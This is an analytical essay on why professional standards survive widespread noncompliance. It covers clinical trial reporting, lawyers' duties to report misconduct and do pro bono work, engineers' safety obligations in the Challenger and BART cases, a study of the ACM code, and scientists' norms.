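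Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register opened, so most of them must have been under way before they were registered. Only one of these 18 found a benefit. Registering a trial partway through still makes it harder to switch outcomes once the results are in, but it is a weaker safeguard than filing a plan at the start. Such a large fall in positive results under this weaker safeguard also suggests that something besides registration contributed.

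### Public tracking and a regulator that hasn't fined anyone

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of the FDA fining anyone. The agency had told them in 2018 that it wanted "voluntary compliance". They thought publicity might help in the meantime, and set up a public tracker. The tracker, now called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* and run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists overdue trials, names and ranks sponsors, and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The institute's staff were still updating it in November 2026.

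The tracker's effect is unclear. The share of trials reporting on time levelled off in July 2018 and had not improved by September 2019, so early publicity did little to make reporting more punctual. More sponsors have eventually reported, though. In 2019, 36% of due trials had no results on the register. By 2026 the figure was 21.5%, according to an independent tracking tool cited in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, by the campaign group TranspariMED.

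Part of that improvement would have happened even if sponsors had become no more punctual, because late sponsors had more time to post their results. In 2019 every trial in the audit was less than two years past its deadline for posting results, but by 2026 the oldest was eight years past. A fair test would compare tracked sponsors with similar untracked ones, but the tracker covers everyone, so there is no obvious comparison group.

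The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send more notices, impose fines and publish its preliminary notices. The FDA (2024) granted the petition in part. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it made the preliminary notices public but declined to promise fines, citing its discretion.

The FDA sent 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, according to Wicks and Clissold. By July 2026, the table of enforcement actions on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices, the first from April 2021, and no fines. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

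In its largest effort so far, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026 about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. It said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. According to TranspariMED, the legal scholar Christopher Morten feared that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and another legal scholar, Holly Fernandez Lynch, wanted fines. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expected the letters to produce hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders had worked in Europe. TranspariMED isn't neutral, because it had suggested the approach to the FDA, but it plans to test the prediction by obtaining the list of recipients and checking how many have since reported.

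Europe has had much the same problem. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study published in 2026 which found that half of Europe's medicine trials were breaking a new transparency law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European regulator in June, and in July it announced measures to improve reporting.

### Why strangers can count these breaches

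Outsiders can check the reporting deadline because the register lists the occasions on which it applied. Each entry names a sponsor and gives a completion date. Anyone can add a year to that date and see whether the results are there, without asking sponsors how they behaved or relying on a colleague to complain. (AI companies release their models publicly, so outsiders can count in the same way whether a promised safety report came with each one.)

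FDAAA also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries. If a trial looks overdue because its sponsor entered a wrong date, the sponsor has still broken the law. A small university team can therefore publish a list of apparent offenders with some confidence.

The count leaves out some trials. Whether the law covers a trial sometimes depends on whether the trial is part of a confidential application for approval of a new drug. The register doesn't show this, so DeVito and colleagues left such trials out. The FDA can see the confidential files, but TranspariMED says that checking them one by one is slow and is a main reason for the lack of enforcement. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, which the tracker had not counted as of that October. The count also omits trials that nobody registered.

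Even so, the uncertainty is modest. In 2026 the share of missing results was 21.5% according to the independent tool and 29.6% according to the FDA, which used different criteria for which trials to count. Researchers who posted results on time but changed their outcomes are much harder to count, because someone has to compare each paper with its plan.

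## Lawyers' duty to report misconduct and goal of unpaid work

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of American lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, usually with changes. Rule 8.3 requires lawyers to report serious misconduct by other lawyers, and a court can suspend a lawyer who doesn't. Rule 6.1 sets a goal of at least 50 hours of unpaid legal work a year for every lawyer, but there is no penalty for doing none. Many lawyers miss the 50-hour goal, and many probably also fail in their duty to report misconduct.

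### What lawyers must report

The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Reporting professional misconduct* uses the ABA's wording. A lawyer who learns that another lawyer has broken the professional rules must report it if the violation "raises a substantial question" about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. The Colorado Supreme Court explains in its guidance that the reporting lawyer must know of the violation, not just suspect it.

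According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Opinion No. 90-28* (1991), a lawyer who hears about misconduct second-hand doesn't have to find out whether the story is true. Lawyers can therefore avoid the duty to report by not asking questions. But a lawyer who knows of misconduct must report it even if the disciplinary agency has already heard about it from someone else. This rules out the excuse doctors gave most often for not reporting colleagues, that someone else was taking care of the problem.

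The Model Rule has a large exception for information that lawyers must keep confidential under Rule 1.6, which covers nearly everything they learn while representing a client. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* concluded that a lawyer "need not, and should not" report misconduct learned this way unless the client agrees. Lawyers learn a good deal about one another through their clients' cases, so the exception probably excuses them from many reports they would otherwise have to make. It also makes the compliance rate even harder to estimate than it is for doctors, because a researcher would need to know what each lawyer knew and whether it was confidential.

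A few states have weakened the rule itself. Washington Courts' *Reporting Professional Misconduct* is almost the same as the ABA's Model Rule, but a lawyer "should inform" the authorities rather than "shall", which in effect turns the duty into a goal.

### In re Himmel

The best-known case about this duty is *In re Himmel*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in September 1988. James Himmel's client, Tammy Forsberg, had been hurt in a motorcycle accident. Her previous lawyer, John Casey, had negotiated a $35,000 settlement and kept all of it, including the $23,233.34 that belonged to her. In 1983 she hired Himmel to get her money back.

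Himmel drafted an agreement in which Casey would pay $75,000 and Forsberg would not start any criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings against him. Himmel was to receive a third of anything above her original share:

(75,000 − 23,233.34) / 3 ≈ $17,256.

Casey didn't pay. Himmel sued him and won a $100,000 judgment, but Forsberg recovered only another $10,400 through Himmel's efforts. Himmel took no fee, and he never told the state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) what Casey had done.

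When the ARDC charged Himmel, he argued that Forsberg had told him to get her money back and do nothing else, that she had contacted the ARDC herself, and that what she had told him was privileged. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that a lawyer's duty to report doesn't depend on what the client wants or has already done, and that the information wasn't privileged because Forsberg had discussed it in front of her mother and fiancé and had let Himmel raise it with the insurance company and with Casey.

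The Illinois rule at the time exempted only privileged knowledge from reporting. Under the Model Rule's broader exception, Himmel could probably have argued that his client's instructions required him to keep quiet. He might therefore have faced no penalty in many other states.

Even the ARDC's own boards didn't think Himmel deserved much punishment. The Hearing Board recommended a private reprimand, and the Review Board wanted to dismiss the case. The court suspended him for a year. It was "particularly disturbed" that he had drafted a settlement with Casey instead of reporting him, and it thought that an earlier report might have spared other members of the public. (Casey went on to take money from many more clients.)

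*Himmel* is a weaker threat than its fame suggests. Besides staying silent, the lawyer in the case had drafted an agreement that exchanged silence for money, which the court regarded as an offence in itself. A lawyer who only stayed silent could reasonably have expected a milder penalty.

### Reports from Illinois lawyers after Himmel

In 1989, the first full year after the *Himmel* decision, 922 of the ARDC's new investigations began with a report from a lawyer, according to its *1989 Annual Report* (1990). The total number of new investigations rose by 877, or 17.7%. We don't know how much of this increase was due to *Himmel*, because the ARDC's *1988 Annual Report* (1989) doesn't count lawyers' reports separately.

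Investigations had also been rising for other reasons, from 2,721 new ones in 1984 to 4,996 in 1987, when Himmel's case was still undecided. But the number levelled off at 4,945 in 1988, so the jump the following year does look like a response to something new.

*Himmel* is one candidate, but there are others:

- **Operation Greylord.** This federal investigation of bribery in Chicago's courts had led to the disbarment or suspension of 50 lawyers and judges by the end of 1988. It may have made lawyers less tolerant of corrupt colleagues. Its direct effect on the caseload was small, with only 41 charges in 1988 classed as related to it.
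- **Immunity from lawsuits.** The Illinois Supreme Court protected people who complain to the ARDC from being sued, but it did this only in October 1989, too late to explain most of that year's reports.
- **Publicity.** ARDC staff spoke to bar associations and law schools around the state in 1989. These talks probably helped spread the news about *Himmel*, so it is hard to separate the two.

Earlier in 1988, the court had taken a similar position in *In re Anglin*. It refused to readmit a disbarred lawyer who wouldn't name the others involved in his crime, because his belief in a "code of silence" showed that he wasn't fit to practise.

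My best guess would be that *Himmel* did increase reporting, but the evidence can't show by how much.

 

The effect seems to have faded. Illinois lawyers made 416 reports in 2025, according to the ARDC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), although the state had nearly twice as many lawyers as in the late 1980s. That is about 4 reports per 1,000 lawyers, compared with roughly 17 in 1989. Grievances per lawyer from all sources also roughly halved, which accounts for part of the fall. Some of the 1989 reports may have come from lawyers reporting minor matters to be safe.

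The duty is still well known, though. Illinois lawyers use "Himmel" as a verb ("I had to Himmel that guy"), according to an article from the Illinois Courts. In 2018 the ARDC's ethics helpline received 4,083 calls, and 288 of the callers asked when they had to report another lawyer.

Lawyers' reports are also much more likely than other grievances to lead to formal charges. The ARDC's figures for 2010 to 2025 allow a comparison:

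| Source of grievance | Grievances | Led to a formal complaint | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 7,909 | 739 | 9.3% |
| Everyone else | 75,293 | 1,356 | 1.8% |

Lawyers filed fewer than a tenth of the grievances but 35% of those that led to formal complaints. This is partly because the rule covers only serious misconduct, whereas clients often complain about neglect or unanswered calls. Some of the cases lawyers reported would also have reached the ARDC anyway. Even so, it makes sense for a regulator with limited staff to read lawyers' reports first. In the Los Angeles Times' *When it comes to crooked colleagues, California lawyers can remain silent* (2022), Louisiana's chief disciplinary prosecutor, Charles Plattsmier, likewise said that he received few mandatory reports but that they were usually among the most significant.

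Plattsmier also said that Louisiana gets "pretty good compliance", though he had no obvious way of knowing. A rough calculation for Illinois suggests otherwise. In the 2009 survey of American doctors, 17% had known of an unfit colleague in the previous three years. If the same share of Illinois's 76,000 practising lawyers learned of serious misconduct between 2023 and 2025, that would be about 13,000 lawyers. Lawyers made 1,249 reports in those years, or on that assumption about one for every ten lawyers who knew. The true compliance rate could be much higher, since confidentiality would excuse many of those who didn't report and lawyers may see less of one another's work than doctors do, but these corrections would have to be very large to make compliance look good.

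In 1992, four years after *Himmel*, lawyers who stayed silent still faced very little risk of punishment. Of the 6,717 charges that the ARDC classified that year, only seven alleged that a lawyer had failed to disclose another lawyer's misconduct or a fraud on a court (ARDC, 1993). Neither failure appears among the types of misconduct alleged in the year's 95 formal complaints. Lawyers who reported because of *Himmel* were probably responding more to a memorable example than to the actual odds of punishment.

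### California after Girardi

California lawyers had no general duty to report one another's misconduct until 2023. Many thought reporting a colleague was disloyal and called the proposed requirement the "snitch" or "rat" rule.

The Tom Girardi scandal built political support for requiring California lawyers to report other lawyers' misconduct. Girardi, a celebrated Los Angeles lawyer, had stolen from his clients for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another legacy for Tom Girardi* (2022). Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023 with embezzling more than $18 million, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2024. Some of his colleagues had allegedly known about the thefts and said nothing. California's Supreme Court approved a reporting rule in June 2023, and it took effect that August, according to *We're All Snitches Now* (2024), a training presentation by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

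Lawyers in California filed 604 complaints about other lawyers between August 2023 and March 2024, 82% more than in the same months a year earlier. *CA Snitch Rule Drives Atty Ethics Reports ... And Confusion* (2024) gives these figures from the State Bar, the state's regulator. They imply that complaints rose by about 272, from about 332. Lawyers filed 63% of the later complaints, or about 381, under the new reporting rule, so roughly 100 of these would probably have been filed without it.

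This evidence is better than Illinois's because it includes a count from before the change. But it covers only eight months, and the Girardi scandal could have prompted some lawyers to report even without a new rule. The new rate is about 3.4 complaints a year per 1,000 lawyers, up from about 1.9, which brings California close to Illinois. California reached this level without a famous suspension, which suggests that adopting a duty can change conduct before anyone enforces it. But more complaints don't necessarily mean more discipline. The State Bar also received far more complaints from other people, and it opened more than 18,156 cases in the year to June 2024, according to the State Bar of California's *2024 Annual Discipline Report* (2024).

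The rule probably would not have stopped Girardi. The State Bar of California had received more than 200 complaints about him since 1983, many alleging that he had taken clients' money, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee. Reports the State Bar has since published on its own failures describe how senior staff ignored warnings about Girardi's influence, and how officials made "questionable terminations" of two of its lawyers who wanted to discipline him. A report from a colleague might have carried more weight than a client's complaint, but it would have gone to the same agency.

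### Fifty hours of unpaid work

Rule 6.1 could have been a duty as well. In 1980 an ABA commission chaired by Robert Kutak published a draft of the Model Rules under which every lawyer "shall" do unpaid work in the public interest and report on it each year. Many lawyers objected. Some called it forced labour, and others thought the government should pay for legal help for the poor. The commission changed "shall" to "should", much as Anthropic later turned some of its safety commitments into recommendations.

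The ABA adopted the weaker version in 1983 and added the figure of 50 hours in 1993. According to an official comment on the rule, disciplinary bodies are not meant to enforce it. Since 2002 the rule has opened with the statement that every lawyer has a "professional responsibility" to help people who can't pay. That wording suggests a duty, but the 50 hours are only a goal that lawyers "should aspire" to reach.

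The ABA's *Supporting Justice* (2018) reports a survey of more than 47,000 lawyers in 24 states. The lawyers averaged about 37 hours of unpaid work in 2016, and about a fifth reached 50 hours. Both figures are probably too high for the profession as a whole. Lawyers chose whether to answer, and those who had done unpaid work had more reason to. Respondents also had to remember or estimate their hours for the previous year.

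Some states avoid relying on lawyers who choose to answer by requiring every lawyer to report their unpaid hours. Florida was the first, in 1993, and others, including Maryland and New York, followed. Illinois lawyers must report their hours when they renew their registration each year, even if the total is zero. The ARDC's *2019 Annual Report* gives a total of 1,855,763 hours for 2016, the year that the ABA survey covered, or about 20 hours per registered lawyer. Even if the 69,572 who were actively practising did all of the work, the average would be only 27 hours. Illinois may differ from the surveyed states, but a gap this large suggests that more generous lawyers were more likely to answer the survey.

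By 2025 only 30% of Illinois lawyers reported any unpaid work. They averaged 59 hours each, which the ARDC compares favourably with the ABA's 50. But the goal applies to every lawyer, and the average for all of them was

1,720,775 / 96,997 ≈ 17.7 hours.

At most 30% of the lawyers reached 50 hours, and the true share is lower if any of those who did unpaid work did less than that. Of the others, 9,588 said their employers didn't allow unpaid work.

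Mandatory reporting hasn't stopped unpaid work by Illinois lawyers from declining. The total fell from 2.03 million hours in 2014 to 1.72 million in 2025, although the number of lawyers grew. It might have fallen further without reporting, but there is little reason to expect a strong effect, because Illinois keeps each lawyer's answer confidential. A lawyer who reports zero hours every year faces no embarrassment, unlike a university that appears on the public list of overdue clinical trials.

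### Which provision changed conduct more

There is better evidence that the duty to report misconduct changed lawyers' conduct than that the goal of unpaid work did. Complaints by lawyers rose by 82% when California adopted a duty to report. No comparable change is known to have followed the ABA's decision to set a goal of 50 hours of unpaid work. Far more lawyers do unpaid work than report a colleague. In Illinois in 2025, 29,126 lawyers did unpaid work, and there were only 416 reports. But many lawyers would do unpaid work without Rule 6.1, because they care about a cause or their firm encourages it, so these counts don't show how much each rule changed conduct.

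The comparison isn't entirely fair to the goal of unpaid work. Reporting a colleague takes a few hours at most, and a lawyer may never have to do it, whereas 50 hours a year is more than a week's work. Making unpaid work a duty might also have led lawyers to give grudging or incompetent help to people who badly needed a good lawyer.

Requiring lawyers to give money would have been easier than requiring them to give time. Illinois already takes $95 for legal aid from the annual fee of nearly every active lawyer. This raised $7.4 million in 2025, about $556,000 more than the year before, mainly because the state had ended a discount for new lawyers. Voluntary donations raised more, $17.9 million, but came from only 15,392 lawyers.

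Calling the 50 hours a goal had advantages. The draft that made them mandatory had met so much opposition that the realistic alternative may have been no rule at all. A goal also makes it easier to get honest answers. In 2025, 67,871 Illinois lawyers told their regulator that they had done no unpaid legal work. They could say so without admitting to misconduct. A regulator could not expect such frank answers if it asked lawyers how often they had failed to report a colleague.

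## Engineers' duty to put public safety first

American engineers have a duty to put public safety ahead of the interests of whoever pays them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) makes this the first canon of its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, which requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Most engineers are unlicensed, so they could ignore this duty without risking their right to work.

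The electrical engineers' code of 1912, one of the first American engineering codes, put the client's or employer's interest first (Luegenbiehl and Davis, *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, 1992). Under that code, an engineer's duty to the public was mainly to inform people about engineering. By 1977 a joint code put the public first, and most of the major societies adopted it at least in part.

The NSPE's code keeps the older duty of loyalty to employers alongside the newer duty to put public safety first. Engineers must still be "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers. One confidentiality clause allows disclosures that the code authorises, but a later clause has no such exception, so an engineer who wants to keep quiet can cite the code as a reason.

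### Engineers without a licence

Licensed engineers have an obligation to safeguard the public, according to NCEES (2026), the national council of the state boards that license them. But in 1978 only about 30% of roughly a million practising American engineers had a licence. Most engineering graduates still don't have one, according to *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023).

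Every state exempts some kinds of engineering work from licensing, so engineers who do that work without a licence have none for a board to revoke. Swenty and Swenty found that the number of exemptions ranges from 3 in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. Thirty-eight states exempt engineers in manufacturing, 38 exempt people in defence, space or aerospace, and 32 exempt those who work for private utilities.

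The societies that write the codes could expel members who break them, but Luegenbiehl and Davis say the societies generally don't enforce their codes. An engineer who breaks one will probably suffer nothing worse than a guilty conscience and the bad opinion of colleagues.

The societies also disagree about whether more engineers should need a licence. The NSPE wants states to phase out the exemptions for industry. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), supported the exemptions, arguing that ending them would burden engineers and companies without benefiting the public. It offered to reconsider if nearly all the boards made it easier to use a licence from one state in another. Massachusetts ended its exemption for gas company work after a pipeline explosion in 2018 killed one person and injured 21.

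### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-known test of the safety duty came on 27 January 1986, the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary one and a secondary one behind it, to stop hot gas escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from the main participants.

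Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. Thiokol had calculated that the rings were at 53°F during the coldest previous launch, a year earlier. On that launch, hot gas had got past the primary ring in both boosters and turned the grease "jet black", as the engineer Roger Boisjoly described it.

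Thiokol presented its evidence to NASA by telephone that evening. A weak point was that gas had also passed a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more gas had passed on the colder flight. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F.

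NASA's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said NASA might have to wait until April to meet such a limit.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend launching. When Thiokol gave NASA its new recommendation at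 about 11 p.m., a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had kept arguing during the break. He could see why NASA might question the 53°F limit, but he understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this figure applied to the propellant, which was still at 55°F.

The officials who made the final launch decision didn't hear about the argument, because Mulloy thought his own level of management had settled it. The Commission concluded that these officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The next morning the seals in a joint of the right booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

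### Davis and Vaughan on what went wrong

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the remark about hats shows what a code of ethics is for. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, an essay first published in 1991, Davis (2009) argues that a code is central to advising engineers and judging their conduct. To explain why, he and Luegenbiehl imagine engineering without a code. An engineer who refuses dangerous work on personal grounds can then expect the employer to find another engineer to do it. If a code makes putting safety first part of being an engineer, the replacement should refuse too. Refusing is then less risky for each engineer, so each has a reason to want the others to follow the code.

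Lund could have defended his change of mind only by appealing to Thiokol's interests or his own. But he couldn't accept those excuses from other engineers, since the code exists to rule them out. In Davis's view, he should have told Mason that if Thiokol wanted a manager's judgment in that job, it shouldn't have hired an engineer.

This argument works only if most engineers follow the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that otherwise the code would be "a dead letter" and Lund would have no professional reason to obey it. Their engineer is much like Bicchieri's conditional followers, who prefer to follow a rule if enough others do. Luegenbiehl and Davis take the Thiokol engineers' original recommendation as evidence that engineers were following the code. That is some evidence, but it comes from one company and shows what the engineers did before their client objected.

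The code was also vague about who counted as the public. The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so a strict reader might have left them out. A 1954 version of the NSPE's code required engineers to guard against dangers to "life, limb or property" in their work, which would clearly have covered the astronauts, but the later version lacked this clause.

In her 1996 book on the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers had technical reasons for their decision and didn't knowingly trade safety for the schedule, as Lynch and Kline (2000) explain in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*. The managers on the call were engineers too. The leak on the warm flight seemed to undermine the link with temperature, and they believed that the secondary ring would seal if the primary one failed. Asking managers to decide was also the usual procedure when engineers couldn't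 agree.

In Vaughan's account, the trouble began years earlier. Engineers found damage to the rings, judged it an acceptable risk and kept flying, and each such judgment became a precedent for the next. She calls this the "normalization of deviance", and the Commission's chronology fits it well. Since 1982 NASA had classed the rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a primary seal failed, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The Commission wrote that managers at first didn't see the faulty joint as a problem, later didn't repair it, and in the end came to accept the danger. Each waiver went through an official procedure, so nobody had to feel they were breaking a rule.

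Davis's and Vaughan's accounts also imply different views of the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Vaughan answers that NASA challenged every recommendation equally hard, and that this felt like a reversal only because Thiokol had previously recommended launching. This explains how the burden could shift without anyone deciding to shift it. But if a shuttle should fly only when someone has shown that it is safe, doubt should count against launching, and a manager who demands equally strong proof from both sides has abandoned that rule. Proof of failure was also impossible to get. As the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings, five of the seals held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

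Lynch and Kline have a better objection to giving engineers the last word. Hans Mark, a former deputy director of NASA, took part in twelve shuttle launch decisions, and some engineers opposed the launch each time. If any worried engineer could stop a launch, the shuttle might never have flown. But Davis doesn't need a rule that strong, because at Thiokol the head of engineering himself had presented the recommendation not to launch. Mark's experience also shows that famous cases can mislead. NASA sometimes delayed a launch after engineers objected, but few people remember those occasions, and nobody knows how often engineers fulfil their duty to put public safety first.

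Vaughan seems to have the better explanation of how Thiokol reached its decision, but that doesn't excuse Lund. He knew nobody could say how the rings would behave so far below 53°F, and the safety canon gave him a good reason to stick to his recommendation. The canon was less useful in the years before, when engineers didn't think the damaged rings put safety in conflict with anything else. A narrower rule, such as a ban on launching at temperatures outside the tested range, would probably have helped more, though managers could have waived that too.

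Swenty and Swenty call the licence exemptions a significant factor in the disaster. A licence would have given Lund something to lose, but it would have deterred him only if he had thought he was doing something wrong.

### The BART engineers

Boisjoly told the Commission that managers were entitled to make the decision after listening to an engineer, and that he had done all he could to stop the launch. In 1971, three engineers in California had gone further by taking their safety concerns to people above their managers.

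Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder were engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which was building a railway around San Francisco with automatic train control. The engineer Stephen Unger, whose 1973 article brought the case to the profession's attention, tells their story in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. He is on their side. Hjortsvang began writing critical memos in 1969. In one he predicted that when the whole system was running, a fault would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Managers ignored the memos or warned the engineers not to make trouble.

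In late 1971 the three engineers gave their evidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. According to Friedlander, a journalist who covered BART, Hjortsvang saw this as a last attempt to get management's attention and didn't want Helix to go public. Helix went to the press anyway. The board backed management by a large majority in February 1972. BART identified the three and fired them in early March without giving written reasons.

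That October, three weeks after passenger service began, a faulty speed command made a train accelerate when it should have slowed. The train crashed at Fremont station, injuring a few people. Several independent studies confirmed the engineers' main criticisms.

Both sides used professional codes after the firings. Bruder had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help, and its local chapter investigated and supported the three. In November 1972 some of the society's own officers accused the chapter of unethical conduct, citing a clause against criticising other engineers, as Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* recounts. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter for protecting the public. But the society then withdrew from the dispute, apparently under pressure from members who worked for BART's contractors. (The NSPE's current code is narrower,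 and forbids only untruthful criticism and malicious or false attacks.)

The three sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest American engineering society, filed a brief supporting them. The brief took no position on the facts, but asked the court to rule that every engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, and that an employer who fires an engineer for keeping this promise breaks the contract. If the court had agreed, engineers would have had a legal claim against their employers based on a professional duty that otherwise had almost no enforcement.

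The court never ruled on the question. Soon after the IEEE filed the brief, the engineers accepted a settlement of a reported $75,000, less than a tenth of what they had sought. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. The brief may have helped them in the negotiations, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

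The code didn't save their jobs, and they took between one and two years to rebuild their careers. But the code did give other engineers grounds to defend them publicly. According to Unger, lawyers have used the brief's arguments in later cases, and in 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure for helping members whose employers punish them for acting ethically.

### An experiment with the ACM's code

Cases like these can't show how often a code changes what engineers do, but an experiment can at least test whether people decide differently after reading one. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

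Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

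The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The answers were:

| Group | Would build the cheating software | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 | 1 | 23 |
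| Other students | 7 of 34 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 | 1 | 27 |
| Other professionals | 21 of 56 | 3 | 32 |

(The published counts don't label the two options, but the paper reports that none of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would build the software. Only the less popular option among students fits that.)

About 43% of the professionals who saw the code would have built the software, compared with 38% of those who didn't. That is discouraging, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points lower with the code to 24 points higher, so the code could have had a useful effect that the study didn't detect. Where opinion was evenly split, the code would have had to shift professionals' answers by roughly 27 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even before correcting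 for the 11 tests.

The study also compared a code with a general statement about ethics, so it would show no difference if both made people more careful. Some people in the control group may have known the code already, since 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had one.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Participants also answered alone, without pressure from a boss or support from colleagues. Davis thinks a code works largely by letting engineers expect support from one another. The study could not test this, or whether a code helps people defend a colleague afterwards, as happened at BART. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that giving someone a code before a decision will change the decision. This is a fair test of one purpose of the ACM's code, which the ACM describes as a basis for ethical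 decision making.

McNamara and colleagues adapted their design from an experiment by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard (1998), which had also found that a code, in that case a corporate one, had no significant effect on business students. However, several other studies outside software have found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal may have influenced students more than reading the code did. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would build the software, but 12 of the 44 others (27%) would. The researchers suggest teaching developers to connect their own decisions with notorious cases, much as Illinois lawyers learned about reporting from *Himmel*. But students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

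## Why a widely broken standard survives

Doctors, medical researchers, lawyers and engineers all have rules that many of them break. The professions differ a good deal in how often members break the rules and in what happens to those who do.

| Rule | Best figure for how many follow it | What usually happens to those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors report unfit colleagues | 67% reported the latest case (US, 2009) | Nothing, though boards can discipline them |
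| Sponsors post trial results within a year | 41% on time (US, 2019) | A public list names them, but the FDA hasn't fined anyone |
| Lawyers report serious misconduct | Unknown, probably low | Nothing, with rare exceptions such as *Himmel* |
| Lawyers do 50 hours of unpaid work | At most 30% (Illinois, 2025) | Nothing, by design |
| Engineers put public safety first | Unknown | Nothing for most, who have no licence to lose |

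None of these professions has dropped its rule. If anything, evidence of breaches has made rules stricter. Congress turned part of the duty to publish trial results into law, and California adopted its reporting rule after the Girardi scandal. So neither low compliance nor weak enforcement is enough to end a standard. There are at least five explanations for why such standards survive, and some fit these cases much better than others.

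### Believing in a rule that others seem to break

People may sincerely believe in a rule while thinking that others break it more than they do. The best evidence for this comes from scientists. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science: scientists should share their findings, judge claims on their merits whoever makes them, seek knowledge rather than personal gain, and take seriously any evidence against their own work.

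*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) surveyed 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. It covered Merton's norms and two more, that scientists should govern science themselves and that they should judge one another by the quality of their work, not the quantity. It paired each norm with an opposing "counternorm". For instance, the counternorm to openness was protecting new findings in order to publish or patent them first. Scientists rated each of the 12 statements from 0 to 2 on how far it should describe scientists' behaviour, how far it described their own behaviour, and how far it described what scientists typically do.

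Scientists whose scores for the norms and the counternorms were within a point of each other counted as evenly split. Christensen, Freese and Miguel (2019), in *What Is Ethical Research?*, give the approximate results:

- About 90% supported the norms more than the counternorms.
- Between 60% and 70% said that their own behaviour was closer to the norms.
- Only 5% to 10% thought that other scientists mainly followed the norms, and 60% to 75% thought that the counternorms prevailed.

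These answers can't all be accurate. If two-thirds of scientists mostly follow the norms, then the typical scientist does, and most respondents were too pessimistic about their colleagues. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the pessimistic answers are closer to the truth, because people are more candid about others than about themselves. For the same reason, economists who study corruption ask business owners what bribes similar firms pay.

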